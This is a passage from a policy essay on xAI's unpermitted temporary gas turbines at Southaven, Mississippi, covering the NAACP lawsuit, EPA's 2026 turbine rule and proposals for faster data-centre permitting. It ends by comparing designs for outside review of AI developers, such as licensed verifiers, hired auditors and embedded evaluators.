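The NAACP answers that Mississippi's rules exempt fifteen kinds of equipment from construction permits, and that temporary equipment isn't one of them. Mobile sources are exempt, but the NAACP takes that to mean vehicles and other machines that pollute while they move. A federal standard supports this reading by defining a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". The builders had also poured concrete pads, laid gas lines and put up exhaust stacks about three storeys high, which suggests they expected the site to last.

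The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could generate 495 MW and emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A plant in that area counts as a major source at 250 tons a year. A major-source permit would have required xAI to show by modelling that the local air would stay within federal standards, install the best available controls and let the public comment. Fourteen of the turbines had or were due to get catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and the other 13 relied on water injection. These are the plaintiffs' figures, and no court has tested them yet.

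The July letter does badly on the six questions. xAI described its own plans. A state official who didn't depend on the company checked them, could have required a permit, and replied before the first turbines arrived. But the official replied two working days after the email and addressed only whether the turbines needed a permit. Nobody asked how much the plant would pollute, and neighbours had no chance to comment. The temporary plant later grew from 27 turbines to 69, still without going before a permit board.

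The March permit seems much better, since the hearing came first and the state could have refused. But it authorises the permanent plant of about 1.2 GW and doesn't legalise the temporary turbines. The state has since let some of those run for another five months because the permanent ones are late. According to TecnoAndroid, the company has promised to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027.

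### What the EPA decided

In January 2026, the EPA issued a national rule on emissions from new gas turbines. It does not appear to have made any finding about Southaven, although some news reports and campaigners say it ruled against xAI. Earthjustice, the law group representing the NAACP, says in a photo caption on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, that the agency ruled that "such turbines require permits".

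The rule created a category with its own standards for small and medium turbines in temporary use. A turbine that stays in place for more than 24 months loses that status for its whole period of operation, and its owner becomes liable for any breach of the ordinary standards, according to EPA's fact sheet (2026). The first Southaven turbines would reach 24 months on 1 August 2027, just after their promised removal.

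The rule also exempts portable turbines that count as nonroad engines, a class meant for movable machinery. But nobody can use this exemption until the EPA writes emission standards for them, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*. Trinity also sent Mississippi the reports on xAI's turbines.

A temporary turbine can qualify for lighter emission standards and still need a construction permit. In *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), the law firm Clark Hill nonetheless describes a significant reduction in developers' permit duties for certain data-centre turbines. Clean Air Task Force objects in *EPA's final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026) that the standards for most turbines are looser than modern controls could achieve.

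### What the courts have decided

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue over violations. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's case to end it. The department argues in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that the executive branch makes the final decision about enforcing federal law, and that a court shouldn't review its reasons.

The department supported its motion with a declaration from the military's chief AI officer, who wrote that xAI's Grok was one of three advanced models suitable for critical work on classified networks. The officer added that Grok had helped American forces use 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and that a power shortage could prevent upgrades. Mississippi's government said a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense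 of Musk's xAI* that the head of the EPA also joined the motion in July. Every government body with power to enforce the permit rule at Southaven had then sided with xAI.

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the suit but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act. She also considered the national-security concerns irrelevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

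Eleven days later she rejected xAI's own motion. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she concluded that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, that the NAACP has the right to sue, and that citizen suits don't take over the president's constitutional powers.

The state's exemption has therefore failed its first test in court. The judge has not yet decided whether xAI is liable or whether the turbines must stop while the case continues, and an appeal could undo her rulings. Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026) reported on 30 November that the federal government had asked for permission to appeal. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects the questions to matter well beyond Southaven (*Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026).

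A fine alone might not deter much. The maximum is $124,426 for each day of a violation. If the court counted one violation a day from the arrival of the first turbines until 1 December 2026, the total would be about $61 million. A cluster the size of Colossus 1 earns that much in a day and a half at the reported rent. The NAACP alleges several violations, so the total could be a few times higher, but an order to switch off the turbines would cost the company far more.

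### The case for speed

xAI's defenders argue mainly from national security and the economy. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) makes a more general case, based on construction schedules. The company expected one frontier training run to need a 5 GW data centre in 2028, and the American AI industry as a whole to need at least 50 GW. A gigawatt-scale site can take two years to build, so one due to open in 2028 would need its main approvals by 2026. Anthropic found that many approvals take at least that long. Power plants typically wait four to six years for a grid connection, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average. China usually issues construction permits in three to six months.

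Anthropic proposes leasing Defense and Energy Department land, which would avoid state and local zoning. It also proposes that officials do one "programmatic" study of the environmental effects data centres share, so that later reviews could focus on each site. It suggests new categorical exclusions for some power projects, but it doesn't recommend copying China.

The programmatic study is the easiest of these to defend, because officials still do the review, but they do it once and earlier. Leasing federal land to avoid zoning is harder to justify, because it removes the one decision that the neighbours' elected representatives make. Anthropic also needs this electricity for its own models, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much review the country can do without.

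The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster construction, proposes Special Compute Zones where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, using new NEPA exclusions and the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In exchange, AI companies would have to protect their models and chips against theft by foreign governments.

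The institute argues that the market won't produce this protection, because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Developers value speed enough to accept weaker security for it. By the institute's figures, an H100 and its share of the data centre cost about $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity adds only about 5% to that. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for a month would therefore cost their owner roughly $94 million.

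Special Compute Zones are the only fast track described here that would require the applicant to meet a condition specific to AI, in this case security. Their value depends on who checks that security. If the company merely promised it, the zone would replace public review with self-certification. Government experts would need to test the defences before the chips were switched on, because an official can't take back a fast permit once the building is up.

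### The case against shortcuts

The speed of the project harms people near Southaven, who get little of the benefit. The plant is half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice. A nurse who rents a house less than a mile away has worn earplugs at night to block the turbine noise and worries about asthma, according to the NAACP complaint. Local ozone exceeded the federal standard before the turbines came. In Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution*, a resident named Tipton asks for "strict guidelines" that the company follows "to the T".

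These objections can be met without banning the data centre. The residents want the controls and the hearing that an ordinary permit would have brought. Some of the turbines had catalytic equipment, so better controls were clearly possible.

The Southaven timetable can support arguments both for and against faster permitting. If xAI had waited for the March 2026 permit, it would have lost at least seven months of power from the site, a major setback for a company racing to train a model. But when the state extended the use of the temporary turbines, the permanent ones already had their permit and had not yet been delivered. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report which found that waits for some large gas turbines exceed five years. Faster permits can do little to shorten those waits.

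Skipping review can also push the delay to a worse time. xAI now faces a possible shutdown of machines that its cluster depends on. *Nonprofits Seek To Halt Texas Data Center Support Projects* (Monterose, 2026) reported in November that Public Citizen and the Sierra Club had asked a federal court to pause work on power plants and diesel generators for two data-centre campuses in Texas. A developer with a well-documented permit could also be sued, but would have a much stronger defence.

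### Reviewers of AI safety

Outside checks on AI models are newer than air permits and mostly voluntary. Three kinds gained support in Washington or the industry in 2026.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, includes independent verification organisations. In the usual design, these are private bodies that the government licenses to check developers. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes one version. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and the government would set the goals and could revoke the licences of regulators that did poor work.

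The White House accord relies on external auditors whom the companies themselves hire.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These are outside specialists who work within a company and follow its models through development. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

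| Question | Verification organisation, in the usual design | Accord auditor | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence? | The developer, with tests by the organisation | Mostly the company | The company, but the evaluator can see the work first-hand |
| Who checks? | A private body with a government licence | A firm that the company hires | Outsiders whom the company admits |
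| Who pays? | Usually the developer | The company | No law settles this |
| Can the checker stop the project? | Only if the law makes its certificate compulsory | Not by law | Only if the company has agreed to obey |
| Is the file public? | Depends on the statute | Up to the company | Up to the company |
| Does the check come first? | It can | Mostly not, since the models and clusters already exist | It can, including during training |

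A verification organisation could come closest to independent review if the bill both created the licence and made certification compulsory before training or release. The organisation's refusal would then work like a regulator's. If certification were optional, a developer could train without it. The bill would also have to deal with competition between verifiers, because a developer that can choose among several has a reason to pick the most lenient.

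An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much auditors' independence matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditing an AI model is harder because there is no smokestack reading to repeat, but the same changes in hiring and payment would be easy to make.

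The accord's auditors have none of these protections so far. They may still find weak security or missing records, as a company's financial auditors do, and a board that receives a bad report may act on it. The Illinois audits will at least be free of financial ties, but neither arrangement lets the auditor prevent a training run.

Embedded evaluators have better access than an auditor who visits once a year. They could see a dangerous result during training, when stopping would still help. But they depend on the company for desks, data and their continued presence, and they may grow friendly with the people they watch.

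Nuclear regulation offers a way to preserve evaluators' access while making them less dependent on developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power reactors and limits how long they stay at any one plant. Reactor owners pay for much of this through fees, but the commission chooses the inspectors and can order a reactor to shut down. An AI permit law could similarly have a regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on developers. An evaluator's written objection would suspend the training run for a fixed number of days while officials decided whether it could continue.
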